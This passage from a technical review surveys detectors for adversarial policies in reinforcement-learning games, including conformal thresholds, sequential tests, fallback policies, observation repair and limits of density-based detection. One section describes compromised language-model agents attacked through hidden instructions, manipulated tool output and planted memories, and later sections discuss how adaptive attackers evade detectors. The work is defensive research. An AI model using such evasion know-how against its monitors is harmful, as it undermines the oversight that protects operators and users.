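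The tests covered random noise, small perturbations calculated from the network's gradients, and frames taken from other games. The standard detector was 88% to 99.8% accurate against the gradient-based perturbations, but it often did no better than guessing on frames from other games. The Breakout detector, for instance, scored 50.4% on frames from Asterix. The outlier-resistant version raised this to 90.6%, but the outlier-resistant detector for Asterix scored only 46.4% on frames from Space Invaders.

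An Asterix player's network can therefore process images of a different game and still produce activations that both versions of the detector classify as normal. An adversary lying on the floor is a much smaller change. Such an adversary did produce unusual activations in the original analysis, but evidently we can't assume the same for other networks. The method would also need changes for simulated robots, because their actions are continuous and don't divide into a short list of groups.

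### Learned transition models and conformal thresholds

A defender can also train a neural network to represent normal transitions. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, used conditional variational autoencoders. Each of these networks compresses the next state into a short code, then rebuilds it from the code and the current state. It learns to rebuild common transitions well but rebuilds rare ones badly, so its error measures how unusual a transition is. The detector uses five such networks and raises an alarm only if all five errors are above the threshold.

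The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which doesn't assume the scores follow any particular distribution. The defender usually collects a set of held-out normal scores, for example 999, and ranks them. If the next normal score comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. A threshold at the 990th-lowest score therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. The argument fails if the scores aren't interchangeable, which is a concern for consecutive steps of one game or a normal opponent with an unfamiliar style.

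This argument limits false alarms, but it can't be used to predict how many attacks the detector will catch, because the calibration data contain no attacks. Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ, where δ is a number the defender chooses. Their algorithm sets the threshold so that a fraction δ of normal errors fall below it. With δ at 0.05 and a single network, the detector would flag at least 95% of abnormal transitions, provided their errors tend to be no smaller than normal ones. But it would also flag about 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but also weakens the guarantee.

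The measured results are more useful than the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88 across four simulated control tasks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The detector beat four earlier ones in every task, but an AUC in this range would still mean many missed cases or many false alarms. The abnormal cases were changes to the physics (such as altered gravity), random changes to the agent's actions, and states the agent had rarely visited in training.

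Altered physics is an imperfect stand-in for an adversary, because gravity still works normally while the blocker lies on the floor. But the victim can't tell the opponent's choices apart from the rest of its environment, so a new opponent does change how one observation leads to the next. Whether that change is large enough to detect depends on the game.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement within the agent's value network instead of a separate density model. They gave this network, which estimates future reward, ten output heads trained on different random samples of the agent's experience. The heads tend to disagree where data are scarce, so high disagreement serves as a sign of low density. In an agent trained to cross a small grid from left to right, the heads disagreed more when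 it had to cross from right to left. Randomly switching off parts of a single network, which takes less computation, did not separate the two cases reliably.

| Work | What it scores | Threshold | What the test involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Victim's activations | None | Adversarial policies, random and normal opponents |
| *Visual Foresight* | Actions chosen on predicted and received frames | Preset | Perturbed frames |
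| Sedlmeier and colleagues | Disagreement about future reward | None | A mirrored grid |
| Zhang and colleagues | Features in the next-to-last layer | Chi-squared table | Noise, calculated perturbations, frames from other games |
| Villanueva and colleagues | Whole transitions | Lowest normal density | Random noise added to states |
| Prashant and colleagues | Next state, given the current one | Conformal | Altered physics, altered actions, rare states |

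Only the original analysis involved adversarial policies, and it did not include an alarm. Later work shows that density-based detectors can be built and can catch some kinds of abnormal input, but not that they catch an adversary.

### From single steps to whole games

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one step can be far too high for a game. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of normal steps and a game lasts 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a game is:

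1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So 39% of normal games would trigger an alarm. To reduce that to 1%, the detector could flag only about one in 50,000 normal steps. The original analysis recorded 20,000 steps per opponent, which is too few to estimate such a threshold because, on average, fewer than one of them would fall below it.

Steps in a real game are not independent. A normal opponent that reaches an unusual position may stay there for a while, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasted ten steps, only about 5% of normal games would contain a run. The defender can't assume such a figure and should measure the false-alarm rate per game on held-out games.

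Pooling scores over time makes an adversary easier to detect. Suppose that normal steps have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that an adversary lowers the average to −1. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the threshold is −3.09, and the detector flags only 1.8% of the adversary's steps. If the detector instead averages the scores of 25 independent steps before each decision, the standard deviation of the average is 0.2, and the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate per decision rises to −0.62. The detector would then catch the adversary in 97% of decisions.

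Correlation between steps weakens this benefit. If those 25 steps carry only as much information as five independent ones, the detection rate drops to about 20%. Pooling also delays detection, and an alarm after 25 steps comes too late if the runner has already fallen. Averaging over many steps can also hide a short attack among steps of normal play.

Some methods classify a whole game at once. In experiments on training with corrupted data, Zhang and colleagues treated a trajectory as abnormal if the detector flagged at least half its states. That rule tolerates scattered false alarms but would miss an adversary that needs only a few strange moves. *OIL-AD* (2024) instead learns from normal sequences only, and calculates features from an agent's complete sequence of states and actions, which can be abnormal even if no single step is.

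Another option is a sequential test, which accumulates evidence and can stop at any time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a version for yes-or-no events, such as whether a detector flagged each game. Suppose the detector flags at most 10% of normal games, and the defender wants to notice an attack that raises this to 50%. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after each flagged game and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after any other game. It sounds the alarm when the score reaches 100, which happens after three games if all three are flagged.

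With normal opponents, the multiplier averages 1 if the detector flags exactly 10% of games (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1), and less than 1 if it flags fewer. The total therefore doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The real test keeps several such totals, each for a different possible attack rate, and averages them because the defender doesn't know the true rate.

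The guarantee holds only if the chance of a false flag never exceeds 10%, whatever happened before, though the games needn't be independent. Single steps would often violate this condition, because one flagged step makes the next more likely to be flagged. Testing whole games is safer but slower. If an attack increased the flag rate to 50%, the test would need about nine games on average to raise the alarm. That delay may be acceptable for an online game but not for a self-driving car.

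*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies likelihood ratios directly to the moves in a game to test whether the players are following a specified policy. This uses more of the information in each move, but the defender has to know the probability of every move under that policy. The method suits settings where the other agents are supposed to follow a known policy. A runner facing unfamiliar but honest blockers has no such policy to check them against.

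### Activation-based detection among language-model agents

The recent work closest to the founding analysis is *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026), which tested a detector called AcMAS on groups of language-model agents that divide up a task and send each other messages. An attacker had compromised some of the agents in each group. The attacks hid misleading instructions in ordinary-looking queries, manipulated tool output, or planted false information in an agent's memory.

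AcMAS takes the final-layer activations at the last token an agent generates and scales them to length 1. It averages these vectors over normal runs to get a single reference point. An agent's score is one minus the cosine similarity between its vector and this point, so the score rises as their directions diverge. The detector flags the agent when the score exceeds 0.12. This model is much cruder than a 20-component mixture because it has only one centre and doesn't account for how the activation values vary together.

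Across five sets of tasks, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of compromised agents found, was between 0.92 and 0.95. The detector wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases. About 50 normal runs were enough to set the reference point, and the check added 0.22% to the agents' running time. Using activations from an early layer instead of the final one lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.71.

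If a 5% false-alarm rate applies to each agent in each round and the errors are independent, the detector would flag at least one innocent agent in 34% of rounds with eight agents. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.12 to balance false alarms against missed attacks, using validation data that included attacks. The detector's performance fell when the agents moved to a different kind of task, and recovered after the researchers added normal runs from the new task.

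AcMAS monitors the activations of the suspect agents themselves, whereas the founding analysis used the victim's. This is possible when one operator runs the whole group on open models. In You Shall Not Pass, the defender can read only the runner's activations, not the blocker's. A hijacked agent also processes inputs that someone has corrupted, which may affect its activations more clearly than a rival's strange posture affects a victim's. The high scores are therefore encouraging for operators who want to find compromised agents in their own systems, but they provide little evidence about whether a victim's activations would reveal a hostile opponent. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker shifts the activations gradually to avoid detection.

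## What the victim does after an alarm

An alarm protects the victim only if it changes what the victim does next. The victim could stop, hand control to a person or another program, switch to a different policy, or try to repair the observation that set off the alarm. A false alarm causes different harm under each response, so a detector that works well with one response may do harm with another.

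### Stopping or handing over control

Whether the victim can safely stop depends on the task. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker wins if the runner never reaches the line, so a runner that stops loses. In Sumo Humans, a game that reaches the time limit is a draw, and the kneeling adversary beat one victim mainly because the victim fell over trying to tackle it. A wrestler that kept its distance after an alarm might avoid losing, though Gleave and colleagues didn't test this. A self-driving car can sometimes pull over, but then an attacker who only wants to delay it can do so by setting off the alarm.

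Handing over control requires somebody who can play better from that position, and a rule for when to call them. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. At every time step, a rule determines whether a novice policy or an expert chooses the action, and therefore also when the novice takes back control. One kind of rule calls the expert when a detector flags the situation as unfamiliar.

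Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is from 0 to 1. If α is 0.4 and the expert controls half of an average-length game, the total penalty is a fifth of the reward the expert would normally earn in a game. A rule that gives the expert control too readily therefore scores badly even if the expert never makes a mistake.

The novice has mastered its training tasks but has no access to the expert until it faces unfamiliar ones. Danesh and colleagues simulate this situation to choose in advance a rule for when to hand over control. They train a weaker novice on only a few tasks and use the fully trained novice as its expert. The simulation requires an estimate of how badly the fully trained novice will do in the new conditions, which a defender doesn't have for an adversary that nobody has trained yet.

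In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, no method was consistently best, and all fell substantially short of the best possible rule. The unfamiliar conditions were new tasks, not hostile opponents, and the simulated experts could act immediately. A person who took over a falling humanoid would have much less chance of helping.

### Switching to a fallback policy

After an alarm, the victim can switch immediately to a fallback policy. In You Shall Not Pass, the obvious candidate is the masked runner, which can't see its opponent. It is nearly immune to the known adversary but bad at normal play, so the victim should use it only when the detector raises an alarm.

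Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but Gleave and colleagues' published win rates are enough for a rough estimate. Let f be the share of normal games with a false alarm, and t the share of the adversary's games in which the detector catches it. The opponents' win rates, in percent, would be:

- Normal opponent: 47(1 − f) + 78f = 47 + 31f
- Known adversary: 86(1 − t) + 1t = 86 − 85t

The table uses assumed values of 5% for f and 90% for t. Only the switching row is an estimate.

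| Runner | Normal opponent wins | Known adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Always masked | 78% | 1% |
| Switches to masked after an alarm | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Dual fine-tuning | 57% | About 10% |

On these figures, switching protects the runner from the known adversary about as well as dual fine-tuning does, and reduces its performance in normal play much less. Switching would still match dual fine-tuning in normal play if the detector wrongly flagged 32% of games. The detector would have to catch about 89% of the adversary's games for switching to do as well as dual fine-tuning against the adversary.

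Switching also helps at lower attack rates than dual fine-tuning does. Compared with no defence, it raises the victim's loss rate by about 1.6 percentage points in normal games and lowers it by 76.5 points in attacked ones, so it reduces total losses if adversaries play more than about 2% of games. Dual fine-tuning raises the loss rate by 10 points in normal games and lowers it by about 76 in attacked ones, so it reduces total losses only if adversaries play more than about 12% of games.

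These results depend on a detector that may not exist. If 39% of normal games had a false alarm, as in the earlier 500-step example, the normal opponent would win 59% of games, slightly more than it wins against the dually trained runner. The estimate also relies on the falsely flagged games being typical, but a detector is more likely to flag unusual games, where going blind may harm the victim more or less than average.

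A bigger assumption is that nobody has trained an adversary against the combined system. Such an adversary might lie down to set off the alarm, then get up and block a runner that can no longer see it. The normal blocker wins 78% of games against the masked runner, although it doesn't have to get up first. An adversary could also trip the runner, as the new adversaries in the fine-tuning experiment did, and masking may not help against that. The dually trained runner has failed against a newly trained adversary, while the switching runner has never faced one, so the table can't show which is safer against new attacks.

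### When the alarm comes too late

The estimate also assumes that the alarm comes at the start of the game, but a detector that pools its scores over many steps will raise it later.

Suppose that in a share d of the games where the detector catches the adversary, the alarm comes too late and the runner loses. In the remaining caught games, the masked runner wins 99% of the time, as before. The adversary's win rate becomes:

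86(1 − t) + t(100d + 1 − d) = 86 − 85t + 99td

With t still at 90%, the adversary wins 18% of games if a tenth of the alarms are late, 32% if a quarter are late and 54% if half are late. Speed can therefore matter more than the detection rate. If a detector caught only 70% of the adversary's games, but always in time, the adversary would win 26.5% of games, compared with 32% when the detector catches 90% but a quarter of the alarms are too late.

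A late false alarm probably does less harm than an early one, because the runner has already covered part of the distance while able to see its opponent. But even a timely switch may not achieve the 99%, which was measured with the runner masked for whole games. If the runner switched halfway through, the opponent's position in the runner's observations would suddenly jump to a typical starting pose.

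The runner's network has no memory, so it would retain no information from before the switch. The victims in the penalty and sumo games use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Masking them after an alarm would leave the adversary's earlier influence in their memory unless the defender also reset it.

The defender must also decide when to let the runner see the opponent again. If the detector reads the activations of the network that is playing, masking will remove the opponent's influence on those activations. The alarm may then clear while the adversary is still on the floor, and the runner would see it again and fall over. One solution is to feed the full observation to a second copy of the network, which doesn't control the runner, and have the detector read that copy's activations. A simpler solution is to keep the opponent masked until the game ends.

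### Learning when to switch

The masked runner was available before the attack, but a victim can also learn its fallback policy during one. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) presents a system with two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks. A supervisor chooses between them, and all three keep learning. The attacker corrupts the agent's observations intermittently.

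The supervisor doesn't look at the observations. It sees each sub-policy's advantage, a measure of whether things are going better or worse than that sub-policy expected. In its simplest form, the advantage is:

reward + γ · (expected future reward from the next state) − (expected future reward from the current state)

Suppose the agent estimates its future reward at 10, receives 1, and then estimates the remaining reward at 6. With γ = 1, the advantage is 1 + 6 − 10 = −3, and a run of negative advantages like this suggests an attack. In principle, this signal could also reveal an adversarial policy, because it depends on how the game is going and not on whether an observation is false.

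Havens and colleagues first tested the two sub-policies with a supervisor that was always told correctly whether an attack was under way. With long periods of attack and normal play, this agent scored 0.55 during training, compared with 0.24 for an agent with a single policy, on a scale where 1 is roughly the score without attacks. In later tests without attacks, the two agents scored 0.99 and 0.47 respectively. The single-policy agent did badly in both situations because it had to learn one response to cover them.

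These figures show the value of separate policies, but not how well a real supervisor would choose between them. In a pole-balancing task, a supervisor trained on advantages learned to use different sub-policies during attacks and normal play, with few exceptions. With the one-legged Hopper robot, however, a single policy coped with the attack better than two policies did, even when a perfect supervisor chose between them, although the single policy did much worse in normal conditions.

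Havens and colleagues acknowledge that their supervisor reacts late, because the agent has to experience a bad result first. The supervisor may also need long periods of attack before it learns what the signal means. A robot that can recover from a few bad steps may tolerate this delay, but the runner's first bad result may be the fall that loses the game.

Keeping separate policies avoids the forgetting that ruined the singly trained runner. A defender could use the original runner for normal play and switch to the singly trained one after an alarm. If the detector caught 90% of the adversary's games in time, the known adversary would win about 18% of games, compared with 9.5% if the fallback were the masked runner.

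A larger set of fallback policies could cover more kinds of opponent. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a bank of known opponent policies, each paired with a response trained against it. The system assumes that the opponent is following one of these policies and calculates an error of 1 − p for each of the opponent's actions, where p is the probability that the assumed policy gives that action.

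Suppose the assumed policy picks one action 70% of the time and three others 10% each. An opponent that follows it produces an average error of 0.48 per step, while one that picks the four actions with equal probability produces 0.75. The system keeps a running total of the errors and subtracts an allowance for the expected error. When the total passes a threshold, the system switches to the response for the policy that best fits the opponent's recent actions.

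This method reuses responses the defender has already learned, so it would meet a new adversary with a response trained against a different opponent. It also needs a short list of possible actions, which the robot games don't have. The system in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) can learn a new response when the opponent fits no known strategy. In a simple soccer game, it quickly detected a new strategy and eventually learned the best response. The researchers had designed that strategy by hand, with a different starting square and direction of approach, so it didn't target the system's weaknesses. The victim also has to keep playing while it learns.

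### Repairing the observation

If the attacker has falsified an observation, the defender can try to recover the true one and leave the policy alone. Villanueva and colleagues added this step to their transition detector:

1. When the detector flags a transition, set aside the new state, which may be false.
2. Search the recorded normal games for transitions with the most similar previous state, action and reward.
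3. Average the states that followed in those transitions, and give the result to the policy as the new state.

The earlier detection tests restored the true state after each correct alarm. Using this imperfect repair instead changed the results a great deal. The next table shows results for the Gaussian mixture detector, using the better of the two ways of scaling the data for each task. A score of 0 means the defence was no better than having no defence, and 1 means performance returned to normal. The score also accounts for how much results varied between games, so it isn't simply the share of lost reward recovered.

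| Task | Attacks at random times | Attacks when the agent expects high reward | Attacks when the choice of action matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole) | −1.71 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Taxi | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

With perfect repair, this detector had made almost no errors, but in Cart Pole the complete defence did worse than no defence. Villanueva and colleagues think the mixture had fitted the recorded games too closely, so once a repair was slightly wrong, the detector no longer classified the transitions that followed as normal.

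Other detectors fully restored performance in Cart Pole against two of the attacks, but none scored above 0.12 against the one that strikes when expected reward is high. That attack often hits several steps in a row, so later repairs build on earlier ones and the errors accumulate. A detector's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole defence will work.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two neural networks. The detector learns to rebuild sequences of normal observations, and raises an alarm when any value in the latest observation differs too much from the rebuilt version. The denoiser learns to turn altered observations back into the originals. To train it, the researchers recorded normal games and added calculated noise to the observations afterwards, so they never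 had to run the robot under attack.

The defence raised the reward in all 40 cases tested, which covered two policies for each of five simulated robots against four attacks. One humanoid policy earned 431 under attack without the defence and 4,849 with it, close to the 5,438 it earned with the defence but no attack. But in one of the weakest results, a four-legged robot earned only 1,042 under its worst attack, compared with 5,538 in normal conditions.

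Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with ATLA, which trains a policy while an adversary alters its observations. The defended policies had a higher average reward under attack in six of ten comparisons and a higher worst-case reward in five. But each of the five robots had two defended policies, one trained with the TD3 algorithm and one with PPO, and the paper compares both with the same ATLA result. The TD3 policies did better than ATLA in most of their comparisons, while the PPO policies had a higher average for only two robots and a higher worst case for only one.

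The defence preserved 91% to 100% of normal reward, even though its least accurate detector wrongly flagged about 5% of normal observations, or about 50 in a run of 1,000 steps. These false alarms did little harm because the denoiser returns something close to the true observation. The masked runner, by contrast, loses sight of its opponent after a false alarm.

When the attacker also targeted the detector and denoiser, the victim's reward fell by up to a further 28% in some cases and rose by as much as 63% in others. Where it rose, the attacker could have kept using the earlier attack, so the new search hadn't found the most damaging attack.

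### When there is no noise to remove

Both repair methods assume that the attacker has hidden a better observation. In You Shall Not Pass, the observation is already correct, because the opponent really is lying on the ground. A perfect denoiser would return the observation unchanged, so the runner would still fall over.

Xiong and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has the same limit. Under it, the performance lost to an attack is at most a constant times the largest distance between a repaired observation and the true one. If the attacker has altered nothing and the denoiser changes nothing, that distance is zero, so the runner is guaranteed to do as well as it normally does on the true observation, which doesn't help when the true observation is what makes it fall. Xiong and colleagues list the founding attack as related to one of their own, since both train an adversarial policy, but theirs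 adds limited noise to the victim's input and never moves an opponent.

An imperfect denoiser trained on normal games might help by accident, because it could replace the opponent on the floor with a standing one and so remove the sight that makes the runner collapse. This would work like masking, except that the imagined opponent could move. The runner might then trip over the real opponent while avoiding the imagined one. The nearest-neighbour method would have a further problem. Because the adversary stays down for the whole game, every repair after the first alarm would build on the previous one, as in the attack that defeated this method in Cart Pole, and the imagined opponent could drift further and further from the real one.

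## Whether a density detector holds against new attacks

A density detector should cope better with new attacks than adversarial training does, for two reasons. First, the defender fits the detector's model only to normal play, so the model can't overfit to a known adversary as the fine-tuned runner did. Second, an adversary that has to look normal has fewer ways to win. In You Shall Not Pass, it could no longer lie on the floor, and if it had to behave exactly like the normal blocker, it would win 47% of games instead of 86%.

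The first reason helps only if the detector assigns harmful play a low likelihood, which the fitting process does not ensure. The second depends on there being few winning strategies that look normal, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Likelihood does not measure danger

The defender fits the density model without information about who won, so the model can give harmless play a low likelihood and dangerous play a high one. In the original analysis, for example, the random opponent looked nearly as abnormal as the adversary, although it won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. A detector would also have wrongly flagged ordinary wrestlers in Sumo Humans. Similarly, a beginner at Go, who would lose to a strong program, plays moves that look nothing like the program's.

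A density model can also assign a high likelihood to harmful play. In the 11-by-11 Go position described earlier, changing one stone moved a program's estimate of White's chances from 80% to 2%. Most density models of board positions would rate the two boards as almost equally likely, although the program badly misjudges only one of them. A density model of the program's activations might do better, since KataGo's activations changed noticeably when a single stone broke a ring.

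The adversaries that tripped the fine-tuned runners might also look more normal to a density detector than the original adversaries did, but Gleave and colleagues measured likelihoods only for the original ones.

### The most likely point in 128 dimensions

A detector that raises an alarm only at low likelihoods treats the highest likelihoods as the safest. This can go wrong when the data have many dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions, where each value is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-likelihood is:

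ln p(x) = −64 · ln(2π) − ½ · (x₁² + … + x₁₂₈²)

Each squared value averages 1, so the sum in brackets is about 128 for a typical sample. The sum is zero at the origin, so the log-likelihood there is about 64 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher and the density is about 6 × 10²⁷ times as high.

Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Their typical distance from it is 11.3, and about 95% lie between 9.9 and 12.7 away. The chance that a sample lands within half the typical distance is less than one in 10¹⁷, because the region near the origin has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a 128-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2¹²⁸.

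A detector that flags the least likely 1% of samples would raise an alarm when the sum of squares exceeds about 168. If an adversary held all 128 values at zero, the sum would be zero, and the detector would rate this very abnormal input as the most normal possible.

Gleave and colleagues' mixture also modelled 128 activations. Each of its components becomes a standard Gaussian after rescaling, so a component's log density is about 64 nats higher at its centre than at a typical point drawn from it. It is not known whether an opponent could push the victim's activations close to a centre, because there may be no legal position that produces those values. The known adversaries pushed the activations away from the centres.

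### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Density models have made this kind of mistake on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a density model built from an invertible neural network, on one set of images and tested it on another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

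| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each photograph has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits. The model assigned house numbers a vastly higher likelihood than the kind of photograph it had trained on. Two other types of deep density model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly assigned photographs a lower likelihood.

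*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that deep density models, when used to detect out-of-distribution (unfamiliar) data, are especially prone to overrate data simpler than their training data. The paper concerns images, but the pattern is worrying for the robot games too. An opponent that lies still produces simpler observations than one that runs and pushes, so a deep density model might rate it as more normal than a real blocker. The original mixture model, which is much simpler and fitted to activations, did not have this problem with the known adversaries.

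#### Testing for typical likelihoods

One remedy is to raise an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, tested whole batches of images this way. Their detector flags a batch if:

|(average of −ln p(x) over the batch) − H| > ε

Here H is the average of −ln p(x) over the training data, and ε is a threshold set by resampling held-out normal data. In the Gaussian example, −ln p(x) at the origin differs from H by 64 nats, so this test would flag the origin.

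With Glow trained on photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of normal batches. But it failed when normal and unfamiliar images had almost the same range of likelihoods. With a different model trained on images of clothing, the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, compared with 5% of normal batches.

The steps of a game form a natural batch, but the adversary influences every step and can make deviations cancel out. In the Gaussian example, if half the steps have a sum of squares of 0 and the other half have 256, the average is 128, the normal value. The batch passes even though no step is close to typical, so the defender would also have to test steps individually.

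Researchers disagree about why the original likelihoods failed. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failure to models of the wrong form, such as a single bell curve fitted to two clusters, which peaks in the empty gap between them. It also finds that more sophisticated likelihood tests failed. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results from a more general version of the typicality test and concludes that the earlier failures don't prove the models were badly calibrated.

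#### Even a perfect density model has no guarantee

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that better-fitted models alone would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the defender chooses to represent the data.

The 128-dimensional Gaussian shows this too. Suppose the defender records each point's distance r from the origin and its direction, instead of its 128 coordinates. This describes the same points, but the density gains a factor of r¹²⁷ to account for the change in volume. As a result, the density at the origin goes from the highest anywhere to zero, and the peak moves to a distance of about 11.3.

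Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change in how data points are represented can give them almost any densities. It can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution the same, so testing for typicality doesn't avoid the problem.

A density detector may still work well in practice if the defender chooses a sensible description. The victim's activations are a good candidate, since they affect what the victim does next. But the choice relies on a judgement about what attacks will look like, and the normal data can't confirm that judgement.

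Le Lan and Dinh suggest making the judgement explicit by comparing two densities, one for normal data and one for a background distribution that represents anomalies. The ratio stays the same under any reversible change in how the data is represented. But the defender has to guess how the anomalies are distributed, which gives up part of the advantage of fitting a model to normal play alone.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

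None of the opponents in the original analysis was trying to avoid detection. Detectors for altered images have often done well in their first tests, then failed once researchers adapted the attacks to evade them. An adversary in a game could likewise learn to win without looking unusual enough to be detected.

How much protection the detector gives then depends on how often the adversary can still win when there is a limit on how unlikely its play may be. Call the average of −ln p(x) over the steps of a game the game's surprise, and define:

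W(c) = the largest share of games that any adversary can win with a surprise of at most c

W(c) never falls as the limit c is relaxed. With no limit, it is the win rate of the best response, which is at least 86% against the original runner. If the defender sets c so that 1% of games against the normal opponent exceed it, W(c) is at least 46%, because the normal opponent wins 47% of games and its wins over the limit make up at most 1% of games.

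The detector is worthwhile if the curve stays low up to the alarm threshold and rises only beyond it. The next table gives two invented curves, each with an unlimited win rate of 86%.

| Normal games with a false alarm | W(c), favourable curve | W(c), unfavourable curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 86% |
| No detector | 86% | 86% |

On the favourable curve, an adversary has to play almost like a normal blocker to avoid the alarm, while on the unfavourable one it can avoid it and still win almost as often. Suppose that, as with the switching runner, each percentage point of false alarms raises the normal opponent's win rate by 0.31 points. At the 1% setting, the detector would then reduce total losses if adversaries played more than about 1% of games under the favourable curve, or about 13% under the unfavourable one.

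On the favourable curve, moving from 1% to 10% would rarely be worthwhile. It would save two more points in attacked games but add 2.8 points of losses in normal ones, so it would help overall only if adversaries played more than half of all games.

These figures assume that the victim always wins after an alarm. An adversary that can beat the fallback policy would do better to set off the alarm on purpose, so a favourable curve alone doesn't show that the detector holds against new attacks.

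#### When an attack leaves no statistical trace

The strictest limit on an attack would require attacked games to look statistically identical to normal ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses the general principle that if an attack leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged, no test on those trajectories can do better than guessing. In the paper's setting, the attacker changes the victim's observations directly, so the victim may see an ordinary game while the real one goes badly.

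An adversarial policy can't falsify the victim's observations. If the victim is a runner that falls before reaching the line, its recorded position shows that it didn't get there. So if complete trajectories had exactly the same distribution as in normal play, the runner would win and lose as often as it normally does, and an adversary that was perfectly undetectable in this way would be harmless.

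This gives some support to the idea that an adversary forced to look normal has fewer ways to win, but a density detector is much less strict, because it only checks likelihoods, and two very different sets of games can have the same likelihoods. Even a test that compares complete distributions may need too many games. The runner's loss rate rises from 47% to 86%, and the sequential test described earlier, applied to wins and losses, would need about 15 games on average to detect that change. The runner would have lost about 13 of them by then. A strong blocker that isn't adversarial could also set off the same alarm.

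### Detecting attacks may be as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that, for image classifiers, detecting an adversarial input is not much easier than classifying it correctly, though one might expect it to be.

His result concerns a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. Suppose it labels a normal image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance d. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for all alterations up to d/2:

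1. Run the detector on the altered image, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within d/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of the accepted image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within d/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most d/2 from the altered image, and so at most d from the original. The detector rejects any image within that distance that it would mislabel, so the label must be right.

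Suppose that, on a number line, 0 is a normal example of class A and 10 is a normal example of class B. The detector correctly labels everything within 1 of these points and rejects the rest, so it doesn't mislabel either example when it is shifted by up to 8. If an attacker moves the first example from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. The detector accepts only the numbers from 0 to 1 in that range and labels them all A, so the classifier recovers the right label.

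The new classifier makes no more errors than the detector and needs no extra training data, but the search in step 2 is usually far too slow to use. The result is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For one detector, the reported accuracy of 75% at a given distance implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He thinks such claims were made mainly because most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks.

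The proof doesn't carry over directly to adversarial policies. It assumes a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality and an attacker who stays within a fixed distance of a normal input. An opponent on the floor isn't a slightly altered version of a particular standing opponent, so the search has no original observation to recover. The victim also has to choose a series of actions rather than a single correct label.

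Tramèr's result doesn't rule out a detector that is much easier to build than a robust runner, but it undermines the general argument that detection must be easier because the victim only has to notice the attack. If a simple detector appears to stop every adversary, weak attacks are a more likely explanation than a breakthrough in detection.

### What is known about the curve

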